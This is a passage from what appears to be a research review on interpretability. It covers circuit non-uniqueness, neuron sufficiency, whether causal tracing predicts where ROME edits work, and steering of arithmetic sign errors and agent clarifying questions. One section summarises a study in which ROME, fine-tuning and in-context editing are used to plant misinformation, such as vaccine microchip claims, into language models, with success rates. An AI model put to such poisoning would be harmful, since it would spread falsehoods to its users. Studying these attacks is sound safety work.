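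The way researchers run a circuit can hide such differences. Suppose a circuit includes the connection from head A to head B but no other connection from A. An edge-level evaluation keeps only that connection, while a source-level evaluation keeps every connection that leaves A. Most earlier studies used source-level evaluation. It raised the accuracy of the core found in all five conditions by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 points in the largest. A core that fails with only its own connections can therefore look almost complete, because source-level evaluation adds connections that were excluded during the search.

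The shared core seems to conflict with the GPT-2 circuits having only 11 connections in common. Part of the difference comes from how shared connections were counted. A connection had to appear in all 20 GPT-2 circuits, but in only three of the five conditions for the larger Pythia core. The GPT-2 search was also for any connections that favored the right name, while the Pythia search was meant to preserve the model's probabilities for every possible next word, which rules out more alternatives.

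*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also leaves open whether the models contain several independent routes to the same behavior. It shows that the search is unstable and that more than one small circuit can reproduce the behavior, but both findings could come from one broad computation that researchers can trim in different ways. To show that the routes are independent, researchers would have to remove whole circuits and check whether the others still work.

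### Were Mahale's circuits really different?

Mahale found that circuits for the same task in GPT-2 small were not interchangeable, which seems to contradict the Pythia results. Pairs of circuits were right or wrong on the same prompts hardly more often than expected from their accuracies alone.

The two studies may disagree less than they appear to. In the four larger Pythia models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of prompts, which is close to what unrelated errors would produce. The circuits had average accuracies between about 88% and 96%. Two circuits that are each right 88% of the time, with unrelated errors, would agree on 0.88² + 0.12², or 79%, of prompts. At 96% accuracy, they would agree on 92%. Agreement between Mahale's most accurate circuits is also close to what unrelated errors would produce.

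The argument that the Pythia circuits are interchangeable therefore depends on the tests that moved connections and activations between bands, and Mahale ran no equivalent tests. Two circuits could perform the same computation and still fail on different prompts, for example because each leaves out different minor connections.

The studies also varied different things. The Pythia study changed the input words but kept the search method and the rule for choosing a threshold fixed. Nearly every circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Mahale varied many analytic choices at once, and a third of the resulting circuits had only 10 connections and did little better than guessing. A fairer comparison would use only the accurate circuits from Mahale's study and test whether connections from one improve another.

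### When several groups of neurons are enough

Researchers often argue that a group of neurons is responsible for a behavior by changing those neurons and showing that the model's answer changes. For example, the company Goodfire asked Qwen3-32B a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer is Scar. When Goodfire removed 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons had little effect. This shows that the group matters, but not whether all 18 neurons are necessary or whether removing a different group would also have changed the answer.

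*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) investigated these questions in smaller models. A group of 12 neurons has only 4,096 (2¹²) subsets, so Yavuz could test them all. Yavuz measured the logit difference between the right answer and an alternative, which Yavuz calls the margin.

The first study tested Qwen3-0.6B on ten two-option questions about capital cities. Setting the 12 selected neurons to zero cut the margin between the options by 27%, while zeroing random neurons barely changed it. Zeroing the selected neurons had similar effects on new and rephrased questions. By the usual standards, this looks like a successful localization of the model's knowledge of capitals.

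But replacing the same neurons' activations with values from other capital questions had almost no effect, because the activations barely varied from one question to the next. Setting the neurons to zero had removed a nearly constant signal that the model relies on for all ten questions. The two experiments give no evidence that the neurons contain information about any particular capital.

The second study used questions with two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to identify Simba before it can answer Scar. Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons from a question about only the first step, whose answer is Simba, into the two-step question. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 10 of 11 questions for Qwen3-1.7B, 10 of 11 for Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 for Gemma-3-1B. Copying the activations of random neurons never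 had this effect.

The whole group was rarely necessary. In the *Lion King* question, the smallest sufficient set, meaning a group whose manipulation is enough by itself to change the answer, had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. In many cases there were also two sufficient sets with no neurons in common:

| Model | Questions where all 12 neurons change the answer | Of these, questions with separate sufficient sets |
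|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 | 7 |

Separate sufficient sets were more common when the model's confidence was low. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a margin below 4 logits, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after looking at some of the results, so the exact split is only suggestive.

Addition can produce this pattern. Suppose that each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1. If the margin is 3.5, any four neurons change the answer, and the group contains three separate sets of four. If the margin is 6.5, changing the answer takes seven neurons, and any two sets of seven out of 12 share at least two. The neurons do the same thing in both cases, so whether the location looks unique depends on how close the model was to changing its answer. The actual effects were also roughly additive,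 though a subset's effect was typically somewhat smaller than the sum of its neurons' individual effects.

Finding two separate sufficient sets therefore doesn't prove that the model has two copies of a mechanism. The sets may be parts of one distributed mechanism, each large enough to change the model's answer when two answers are nearly tied. Activations copied from unrelated two-step questions also lowered the margin substantially, so some of the effect came from disrupting the right answer rather than supplying the intermediate one. Since Yavuz searched only within 12 preselected neurons, other sufficient sets may exist elsewhere in the models.

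### Does it matter if the answer isn't unique?

One response is that an explanation only has to be useful. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute over a patching method. Critics argued that the method could produce its effects through normally dormant pathways, and defenders replied in part that its explanations could still be used to predict and control the model's behavior. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also favors judging explanations by what they let people predict and change.

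Identifying a set of neurons behind a behavior can be useful even if other sets would work too. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 200 neurons accounted for nearly all of Llama 3.1 8B's ability to match verbs to their subjects. When the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city, small groups of neurons represented the intermediate step from city to state, and steering them changed the model's answer.

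Whether usefulness is enough depends on the goal. An engineer who wants a model to answer "Simba" can use any set of components sufficient to produce that answer. But to ensure the model can never give it, they have to deal with every route that could produce it, and finding one sufficient set doesn't reveal how many others there are. Even if certain components work well for controlling a behavior, the claim that it happens *only* there needs evidence against the alternatives.

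Another proposal is to choose the smallest explanation that works. This would eliminate many of the larger circuits in the XOR network, but Méloux and colleagues report that selecting for sparsity still left more than one explanation. They also question whether one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. Where two components feed an OR gate, the smallest circuits can be the same size.

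The smallest circuit also depends on how researchers divide the model. Arora and colleagues found that circuits were about 100 times smaller when they counted the activations inside MLP blocks instead of the numbers in the blocks' outputs. Simplicity is a reasonable way to choose a description that people can work with, but it is weak evidence about which mechanism the model uses, because training doesn't guarantee that the model uses the smallest one.

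Stricter causal tests are more promising because they can rule out wrong explanations. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's internal states and include a reason for every component it leaves out. Current tests often check only the components a circuit includes.

A stricter criterion can make the circuits found for a behavior more alike, as Chen and colleagues showed on the John and Mary task. When they had an existing search program look only for circuits that chose the right name, the two least similar circuits shared 6% of their connections. When they required circuits to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next word, the lowest overlap rose to 34%. The stricter criterion excluded many alternatives, but some of the remaining circuits still differed in most of their connections.

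Méloux and colleagues doubt that any realistic criterion will always leave only one explanation. They compare rival explanations to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. The comparison fits when two explanations give a logic gate different labels that disagree only on inputs that never occur. It fits less well when the explanations name different attention heads, because a researcher can remove one set of heads and see whether the other still produces the behavior.

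## Does localization predict where editing will work?

When several groups of components can produce the same behavior, the group a researcher finds isn't necessarily the best place to make a change. Engineers often work as though it is. Zhang and colleagues' 2026 survey of over 200 papers organizes the practical side of the field around locating the responsible components and then intervening on them. Researchers can test whether localization helps with editing by making the same change in several places and checking whether it works best where the localization was strongest.

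### Tracing and editing one fact at a time

Hase and colleagues made this comparison in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. Meng and colleagues had already found that tracing and editing results matched on average, but averages can match even if the trace of a particular fact doesn't predict the best layer for editing that fact.

Hase and colleagues took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and traced each separately. They restored five neighboring MLP layers at a time and recorded the largest effect at each layer. ROME and its successor MEMIT can change facts by editing layers 4 to 9, but for many of the facts, restoring layers outside that range, such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, had strong effects.

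They then used ROME, which writes a new fact into a single MLP block, to edit each fact at nine different layers: 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28. One edit was meant to make the model place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden instead of Spain. They scored each edit by how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. If an edit raised the probability of "Sweden" from 0.02 to 0.99, its score would be 0.97/0.98, or 0.99.

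Facts with a stronger tracing effect at layer 6 were not, on average, easier to edit there. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score at that layer was −0.13, so the tracing effect accounts for less than 2% of the variation in rewrite score between facts (0.13² ≈ 0.017), and the negative sign has little practical importance. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

### What the regressions show

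Hase and colleagues also pooled the edits from all the layers and used regression to predict the rewrite scores. They compared the predictions by their R², the share of the variation in scores that a regression accounts for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average score)

An R² of 0 means the regression predicts no better than guessing the average every time, and an R² of 1 means it predicts every score exactly.

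| Information used to predict the score | R² |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 0.016 |
| Which layer ROME edited | 0.947 |
| Both | 0.948 |

Once the regression knew which layer ROME had edited, the tracing effect explained just another 0.1% of the variation.

The choice of layer explains 94.7% of the variation in ROME's scores, but most of that variation probably comes from the contrast between layer 28 and the other layers tested. The average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except layer 28, the last one tested. The 94.7% therefore doesn't show that engineers must choose the layer carefully. Suppose that eight layers all average 98%, a ninth averages 50%, and scores within each layer have a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The choice of layer then explains about 95% of the variation, even though it makes no difference which of the eight good layers an engineer picks.

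When nearly every edit succeeds, there is also little variation in scores to predict, even with perfect knowledge of where a fact is stored. In the pooled data, only 5.3% of the variation remained after accounting for the layer, and the tracing effect explained about 2% of that remainder.

This ceiling probably isn't the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion with other measures of success, such as whether an edit carried over to paraphrases and whether it left similar subjects unaffected. The conclusion also held for GPT-2 XL, a second dataset and other window sizes, and when they localized facts by setting activations to zero instead of restoring them.

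### Making the edit more like the trace

Tracing restores a true answer, while ROME inserts a false one, so perhaps the two are simply too different. Hase and colleagues tried four other kinds of edit to test this:

- Tracing reversal makes the model give the answer it gave when its input had a noised subject.
- Fact erasure lowers the probability of the true answer, "Spain".
- Fact amplification raises the probability of "Spain" even further.
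- Fact forcing raises the probability of "Spain" while the subject is still noised. It has little practical use, but its input and its goal are the same as in causal tracing.

They made each kind of edit, along with the original kind, using four methods: ROME, MEMIT (which spreads a change over several layers), fine-tuning of one layer and fine-tuning of five. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left far more room for the trace to improve the predictions than in the first experiment. The trace added at most 3.2 percentage points. Editing exactly the five layers that the trace had restored did not help either.

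The relationship was clearest when Hase and colleagues combined fact forcing with fine-tuning, where the tracing effect added about 3 points, compared with about 1.5 in the other experiments. They attribute the difference to the noise in the input, because it didn't seem to matter which target answer they chose or whether they raised or lowered its probability. Even for fact forcing, ignoring the traces and always editing an early-to-middle layer would work better.

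### How an edit can work in the "wrong" layer

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that other layers supply. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." If layers 16 to 20 together add 5 logits to "Spain", an edit at layer 6 that ends up adding 8 logits to "Sweden" will change the answer, even though those later layers still supply "Spain".

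ROME can plausibly edit a fact at a layer that normally contributes little to it, because its second step searches for whatever vector makes the model give the new answer. That vector can be strong enough to outweigh the other layers. Similarly, drugs that target the enzyme encoded by the gene HMGCR can change cholesterol far more than the gene's common variants do.

Hase and colleagues point out a difficulty with the override hypothesis, which they did not test. Swapping layers badly damages a transformer, because later layers rely on the right information from earlier ones. We might therefore expect it to matter where a new fact enters the residual stream.

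Tracing helped more with choosing the token than with choosing between attention and MLP blocks. ROME works best on average at the subject's last token, as tracing suggested. But both attention and MLP blocks can have large effects in tracing, and researchers needed editing experiments to show that MLP blocks were the better target.

The study covers only short English prompts about simple facts, and its largest model has 6 billion parameters. Hase and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not extend to larger models or other kinds of knowledge.

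### Newer models give a mixed picture

A trace can point to different layers even for different wordings of the same fact. In an example from *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), where the expected answer was "Paris", the trace pointed to layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". A good edit should change the answer to all three, so a trace of one wording is a weak basis for choosing a layer.

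Park and Jo studied editing in masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in blanks in any order rather than left to right. In both of their main models, edits worked best at the last token of the subject, which matched the tracing results. Edits succeeded across a broad range of layers. The best layers overlapped with the traced ones but did not match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by testing them directly.

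Park and Jo also found that choosing the right location did not guarantee a successful edit. Edits worked when the new answer was a single token, but became much less reliable in the diffusion models as answers grew longer. Park and Jo had optimized the edit for a completely blank answer, but these models fill in a long answer in stages. Including the partly filled answers in the optimization restored much of the performance without changing where the edit was made.

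Two studies of models that process more than text give tracing more support. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that editing at layers and words with stronger tracing effects gave better and more specific edits. For spoken questions, tracing selected the same late layers of the audio encoder at both the subject's first and last words, but the tracing effects and the edits were both stronger at the first word. In that comparison, tracing helped to choose the word rather than the layer, much as it had helped to choose the token for ROME.

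*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared choosing layers by tracing with a default of editing the last three layers of a Gemma 3 model. Tracing raised each of the three standard scores by less than half a point. It raised the score on a finer test of generalization from 70.9 to 75.0, but lowered the score on a finer test of whether unrelated knowledge survived from 19.8 to 17.4. Tracing seems to have helped somewhat here, though the default came close on most measures.

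### Does tracing-guided editing rival fine-tuning?

Yan and colleagues write that editing guided by tracing can rival fine-tuning, and cite *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2024). That paper tests whether an attacker could use editing to plant misinformation in a model, such as the claim that vaccines contain microchips. It compares ROME with fine-tuning a single layer and with in-context editing, which puts the new claim in the prompt instead of changing the weights.

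The table below gives the percentage of direct questions to which each model gave the planted answer, for misinformation about everyday subjects.

| Model | ROME | Fine-tuning one layer | In-context editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 90 | 88 | 76 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 85 | 29 | 99 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 73 | 35 | 95 |
| Alpaca 7B | 45 | 78 | 94 |
| Vicuna 7B | 75 | 71 | 97 |

ROME did better than fine-tuning in four of the five models, and in-context editing did better than ROME in four of the five. ROME's advantage over fine-tuning supports it as an editing method but doesn't show that localization makes it work. Chen and colleagues did not compare ROME at the traced layer with ROME at other layers. ROME and fine-tuning also differ in much more than how they choose a layer, so ROME's higher scores may have nothing to do with tracing.

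### Image generators: where the traced layer mattered

Stronger evidence for localization comes from image generators. Stable Diffusion uses a text encoder to turn the caption into vectors and a network called a UNet to gradually turn random noise into a matching picture. Basu, Zhao and colleagues added noise to part of a caption, such as a painter's name, then restored one layer at a time to see whether the picture matched the caption again (*Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, 2023).

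In the text encoder, only the first self-attention layer, at the subject's last token, could restore the picture. This was true of objects, styles, colors and actions. Basu and colleagues then edited that layer to remove styles and objects and to update facts, such as who is president of the United States. Their formula, like ROME's, has an exact solution and limits how far the weights move.

They also applied the same edit to the encoder's other self-attention layers, a comparison missing from the misinformation study. The edit changed the pictures as intended only when applied to the first of the twelve layers. This is almost the opposite of the result for GPT-J, where ROME worked at nearly every layer.

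In the UNet, by contrast, many layers could restore the picture, and which ones did depended on whether Basu and colleagues traced a style, an object or an action. They judged that a targeted edit to the UNet would be hard to make and did not apply their method to it.

A follow-up showed how much this success depended on the model. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, found no single decisive layer in the text encoders of two newer generators, SD-XL and DeepFloyd. They developed another method, LocoGen, which works on the UNet's cross-attention layers, where the picture takes in information from the caption:

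1. Give most of these layers the original caption, such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh".
2. Give a few neighboring layers a changed caption, such as "a house in the style of a painting".
3. Check whether the style disappears from the picture, then repeat the test with other groups of neighboring layers.
4. Use the smallest group that makes the style disappear.

In SD-XL, three of the 70 cross-attention layers were enough to control style, and five to control objects. Editing the layers that LocoGen identified worked in SD-XL and several versions of Stable Diffusion, and worked better than editing all the cross-attention layers.

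LocoGen found layers in DeepFloyd that controlled the image, but editing them failed. The layers also varied with the prompt, starting at layer 6 for the British monarch and layer 12 for the president of the United States. Basu and colleagues attribute the failed edits to DeepFloyd's text encoder, which lets each token draw on both earlier and later tokens. Information about the subject therefore spreads beyond the subject's last token, which was the only one the edit used.

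### Sign errors in mathematics

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar, 2026) tests whether localization can help with steering even where it doesn't help with editing. It studies an error in which a model writes a minus where a plus belongs, or the reverse, but does the rest of the calculation correctly. In one case, a single wrong sign led Qwen-2.5-72B to answer 323 instead of 83.

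The study examined five models on two tasks, calculating the determinants of 4 × 4 matrices and integrating by parts. It used 1,000 cases to choose layers and settings, then fixed its predictions and pass marks before scoring 2,253 new cases. Of the 29 predictions scored, 23 came true.

To localize an error, they converted the residual stream after each layer into scores for the two signs and found the layer where the written sign led by the most. In each of the ten combinations of model and task, this layer was in the last quarter of the network for 70% to 100% of errors.

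To steer the model, they found a direction in activation space that corresponds to writing a minus, and subtracted it at a few late layers that contributed most to the sign. At the highest dose, this flipped between 4% and 93% of the wrongly written minus signs in the new cases. A random direction of the same size flipped only one of 923 in the whole experiment. The results for each model, with the first and second batches of cases mostly combined, were:

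| Model | Determinant errors that peak late | Flip rate, determinants | Flip rate, integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 72% | 39% | 54% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 80% | 28% | 37% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | 35% | 81% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 95% | 34% | 76% |
| Phi-4-14B | 97% | 3% | 4% |

Phi-4 had the largest share of late errors and was by far the hardest to steer, as Agarwal and colleagues had predicted. On determinants, Gemma had the smallest share of late errors and the highest flip rate.

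However, a peak in the last quarter of the network is only loose localization, since that quarter contains 20 layers in an 80-layer model such as Llama. The measure also barely separates the models, because every combination scored at least 70%. Hase and colleagues had a similar problem with the outcome they were trying to predict, which varied little.

Phi-4 is much less puzzling under a finer measure. Agarwal and colleagues also estimated how much each MLP block directly adds to the written sign's lead. A few late layers stood out in the other models, but in Phi-4 about 15 layers contributed nearly evenly. Phi-4's decision therefore comes late but involves many layers, making it the least localized of the five models by this measure.

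Agarwal and colleagues explain Phi-4's resistance partly by this redundancy. The explanation is incomplete, because replacing the outputs of the top 15 layers with their averages reduced the sign's lead by only 1.34 logits, when the median lead was 17.8. If those layers were the main source of the sign, the reduction should have been much larger. Other components may have compensated, or the estimates of which layers matter may be wrong. The size of the lead is also an obstacle to any intervention. Even when the researchers adjusted the dose to each case, they flipped only about half of the cases.

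They also propose that the type of layer predicts how well steering works. Some layers push toward a minus sign whatever the model is writing, while others amplify whichever sign the model has already selected. They expect steering to work well on the first type and poorly on the second. Their own results don't fit this well. Steering flipped 81% of integration errors in Llama, their clearest example of an amplifier, while the flip rates were 28% and 37% in Qwen, their clearest example of the first type.

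A high flip rate also doesn't mean that steering repairs errors. When Agarwal and colleagues applied the same intervention to determinants that Llama had solved correctly, it broke 131 of the 138 answers with a minus at the tested position and none of the 72 with a plus. The intervention controlled minus signs regardless of whether they were correct.

### Agents that ask unnecessary questions

In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) tested both steering and weight changes. They gave language models simple office tasks, such as sending the draft addressed to Sam. Models often asked which draft the user meant even when only one was addressed to Sam. The researchers wanted to stop these needless questions without discouraging questions about ambiguous requests.

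They localized the decision by changing the activation at a single layer, along one direction, just before the model replied. In five models, this turned 72% to 100% of needless questions into actions. Changing the activation along random directions almost never did. The best layer was between 55% and 81% of the way through the network, depending on the model.

Phi-4 was the easiest model to steer here, and steering flipped all 24 needless questions. It had been almost impossible to steer on sign errors, so resistance to steering depends on the behavior as well as the model.

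Zavattari and colleagues then tried to make the change permanent with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices instead of the original weights. One version trained only a band of layers around the best steering site, and the other trained all layers on the same data. In Qwen2.5-3B, the localized version had 3.3 million trainable parameters and the full version had 15 million.

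They scored the results by the burden on a simulated supervisor:

burden = (episodes watched + 2 × interventions) / all episodes

Qwen's burden before training was between 1.40 and 1.54. Localized training lowered it to 0.225 and full training to 0.205, so localized training achieved nearly the same reduction with less than a quarter of the parameters. It also removed fewer legitimate questions. Full training removed 11 to 14 of roughly 100, more than the limit of 10 the researchers had set in advance, while localized training met all of their criteria in three repeats with fresh data.

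The other models mostly gave the opposite result. This table counts the runs that met the criteria for reducing interventions and burden, keeping legitimate questions, and preserving general ability.

| Model | Localized training | Full training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

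After localized training, Gemma never asked a question, even when the request was ambiguous. Mistral-Nemo stopped asking 51 to 92 of its legitimate questions. OLMo-3 stopped asking 12 to 15, which narrowly exceeded the limit. In Phi-4, the reduction in burden varied from 28% to 72% between runs, partly because the model asked few needless questions to begin with.

Even Qwen's success is only partial evidence that the location mattered. Zavattari and colleagues compared training a narrow band with training the whole network, but not with training an equally narrow band elsewhere. Training fewer parameters may itself have limited the damage to how the model handles legitimate questions. The comparison between the first layer of Stable Diffusion's text encoder and the other eleven is a better test of location, because the edits differed only in where they were made.

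### What separates the successes from the failures?

Localization seems most useful when edits would work in few other places. In Stable Diffusion's text encoder, only one layer could restore the picture, and edits succeeded only at that layer. In GPT-J, ROME could insert a fact at almost any layer, so even a perfectly accurate trace would have helped little in choosing one.

Components that can substitute for each other are a bigger problem when the goal is to remove something, because the engineer has to deal with all of them. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, several UNet layers could each restore a picture on their own, and Basu and colleagues concluded that an edit to the UNet would have to change all of them.

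It also seems to help if the localization experiment resembles the planned edit. LocoGen gives certain layers a different caption, and the edit then changes those layers' weights so that the original caption has the effect of the different one. In DeepFloyd, LocoGen replaced the whole caption while the edit relied on one token, so the resemblance was weaker, and the edit failed. Fact forcing also fits this pattern, since its input was the most like that of causal tracing and it had the clearest, though still weak, relationship with the traces.

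The same idea may explain some of the failures in the agent study. The steering experiment tested whether steering one layer could make the model act instead of asking a needless question. The edit also had to teach the model when to keep asking. In Gemma, training three of the 26 layers was not enough to learn the corrections. Training 8 to 12 layers taught the model never to ask, and it took 18 layers to teach it to act on clear requests while still asking about ambiguous ones. The layer where steering changes a decision was therefore far too small a part of the model to train for it to learn when to ask.

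These explanations come from comparing different studies after the fact, so they can easily fail on the next model. Zavattari and colleagues saw this happen twice. After their first two models, they proposed that localized training works when the direction for asking is nearly unrelated to the direction for a general questioning style. OLMo-3 fitted that condition better than any other model they tested, yet localized training failed on it.

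They then suggested that the site's depth in the network was decisive. For Phi-4, the original rule predicted that localized training would meet every criterion, while the revised rule predicted it would remove too many legitimate questions. In the first run, localized training kept enough of those questions but did not reduce the burden enough, so both rules were wrong. Zavattari and colleagues had decided beforehand to stop proposing rules if theirs failed, and left the question open. For now, an engineer who wants to know where an edit will work has to try it in several places, as Park and Jo did.

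## Does a successful edit prove the location?

Finding a place where an edit works is only weak evidence that the behavior is located there if the same edit would also have worked elsewhere. Hase and colleagues found that ROME edits worked at nearly every layer they tried.

The strength of the evidence is a ratio, much like the Bayes factors of fine-mapping:

strength = P(edit works here, if the behavior is located here) / P(edit works here, if it is located elsewhere)

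When both probabilities are close to 1, their ratio is too, and a successful edit provides almost no evidence about location. Researchers seldom measure the second probability. Wang and Veitch (2025) tried to measure it for truthfulness in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*

### Steering a model toward true answers

Wang and Veitch started from a well-known steering method. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, wanted models to stop repeating common misconceptions, such as the idea that scholars once thought the Earth was flat. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions with true and false answers, and proceeded as follows:

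1. Run the model on each question together with a true or false answer, and record every attention head's output at the last token.
2. For each head, train a probe to tell true answers from false ones. The best head in LLaMA-7B reached 83.3% accuracy, while many did no better than guessing.
3. Keep the heads with the most accurate probes. For each one, find the direction θ that leads from its average activation on false answers to its average on true ones.
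4. While the model writes, add ασθ to the output of each chosen head, where σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along θ and α sets the strength.

In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the intervention raised the share of truthful answers from 32.5% to 65.1%. Li and colleagues did not claim to understand what it does inside the model. Still, the result seems to suggest that the model represents truth in the chosen heads.

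Wang and Veitch repeated the experiment on 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 heads. As a control, they applied the same method to 16 randomly chosen heads, repeating the draw 16 times. They multiplied the truthfulness score by a score for informativeness, because a model that always answers "I have no comment" is truthful but useless. Editing the random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. Editing the probed heads worked far better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and many papers would have ended with that result.

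### The same comparison with a better edit

The control put the random heads at a disadvantage because the recipe computes its direction from the same activations that the probe uses. If a head's probe is poor, its average activations for true and false answers may be nearly the same, in which case the direction between them is mostly sampling noise. Pushing the head in that direction is unlikely to make the model more truthful, even if some other direction in that head would. The experiment therefore showed which heads the recipe works on, but it didn't establish which heads could control truthfulness.

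To find out what each set of heads could do, Wang and Veitch searched for the best edit they could make there. They used preference training, which adjusts a model until it favors one answer over another. For a question x with a true answer y⁺ and a false answer y⁻, their method minimizes

[ log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) − 1/(2τ) ]²

where π₀ is the original model's probability and π the edited model's. The last term sets a target. With τ at 0.1, training aims to multiply the odds of the true answer over the false one by e⁵, or about 150, and penalizes overshooting.

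They confined the edit to chosen heads by adding this term to a layer's output:

(aᵀo) × Σ W_h b_h, summed over the chosen heads h

Here o contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer, W_h is the matrix that maps head h's output into the residual stream, b_h is the vector added at that head, and a determines how strongly the edit acts on a given input. Training sets a and b_h.

| Heads changed | Standard intervention | Trained edit |
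|---|---|---|
| 16 probed heads | Clear improvement | About as good as training all heads |
| 16 random heads | Often no noticeable effect | Often as good as the probed heads |

The random heads in the two columns were the same, so the earlier contrast came from the weakness of the intervention.

Sixteen heads might offer enough freedom to produce almost any behavior. To test this, Wang and Veitch picked 24 single heads at random and trained an edit for each. Five of these edits worked as well as training the full model, and none of those five heads had an accurate probe. If that sample is representative, about 210 of the model's heads would each be enough on their own, and a random set of 16 would contain at least one of them about 98% of the time, which would explain why the random sets succeeded.

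The same figures limit what a successful edit at one head can prove. An edit at a random head works about 21% of the time, so even if an edit at the true location always worked, the ratio above would be only 4.8. If 1,024 heads were equally likely at the start, one success would raise that head's probability to only about 1 in 200. However, 19 of the 24 heads fell short, so single heads are not interchangeable.

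As Wang and Veitch describe the experiment, they restricted where the edit writes (b_h) but not what it reads (a), which covers every head in the layer. An edit at a random head could therefore depend on information from a neighboring head with an accurate probe. The results show that an edit can succeed at a head whether or not that head contains information about truth, which is enough to undermine the inference from editing to location, but they don't show that random heads contain this information. The study covers one behavior in one 7-billion-parameter model, and other behaviors may well be more localized.

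The probed heads did give slightly better multiple-choice scores, which compare the probabilities a model assigns to fixed true and false answers. But a model can score well on this measure without writing truthful answers. If an edit makes a true answer ten times as likely as a false one, but both remain very unlikely, the model will probably write something else. Wang and Veitch suggest that the probed heads may matter for what the model "knows" rather than for what it writes, though they caution that this evidence isn't rigorous either.

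### Patching through an unused pathway

Researchers who search for a single direction in activation space, instead of choosing whole heads, can be misled in another way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, examined subspace patching, which changes an activation only along a direction v of length 1:

patched activation = h + (vᵀh′ − vᵀh)v

where h is the original activation and h′ the activation from another input. They showed that such a patch can work through a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

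Their simplest example is a network with three neurons. It copies its input x to the first and third neurons and leaves the second at 0. Its output is twice the second neuron plus the third, which equals x. The first neuron is disconnected because the output doesn't depend on it. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but never varies. Only the third neuron carries x to the output.

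The activations are (1, 0, 1) for an input of 1 and (5, 0, 5) for an input of 5. Suppose a researcher patches from the second run into the first along the direction halfway between the first two neurons, (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). The runs differ by 4 in the first neuron, and the patch adds 2 to each of the first two, giving (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. The researcher might conclude that the first two neurons represent the input, although the network normally uses neither of them to compute its output.

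This can happen in real MLP blocks. Each block in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its activation space are disconnected.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in the indirect-object task. They picked an MLP block that earlier work had found to contribute little. There they used distributed alignment search, an optimization method, to find a direction that made the model act as if the two names had swapped places. They also searched the residual stream just after that block. The table shows how much each patch reduced the correct name's lead in logits. A value above 100% means that the wrong name led on average.

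| What they patched | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

(No direction in the residual stream is disconnected from everything downstream, so there they removed the part that the name mover heads cannot read.)

When Makelov and colleagues removed a part of the MLP block's direction that cannot influence the output, the direction lost most of its effect. Patching the whole block slightly favored the correct name. They think it unlikely that these results come from two signals in the block that normally cancel, partly because they could still find an effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random ones. The direction in the residual stream passed the same checks, so the search method can also find real structure.

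### The link to rank-one edits

ROME adds a rank-one matrix abᵀ to W, the second matrix of an MLP block. For an activation h, this adds (bᵀh)a to the block's output, which is the fixed vector a scaled by a number that depends on the input. Patching h along v with the value from another activation h′ adds (vᵀh′ − vᵀh)Wv, which has the same form.

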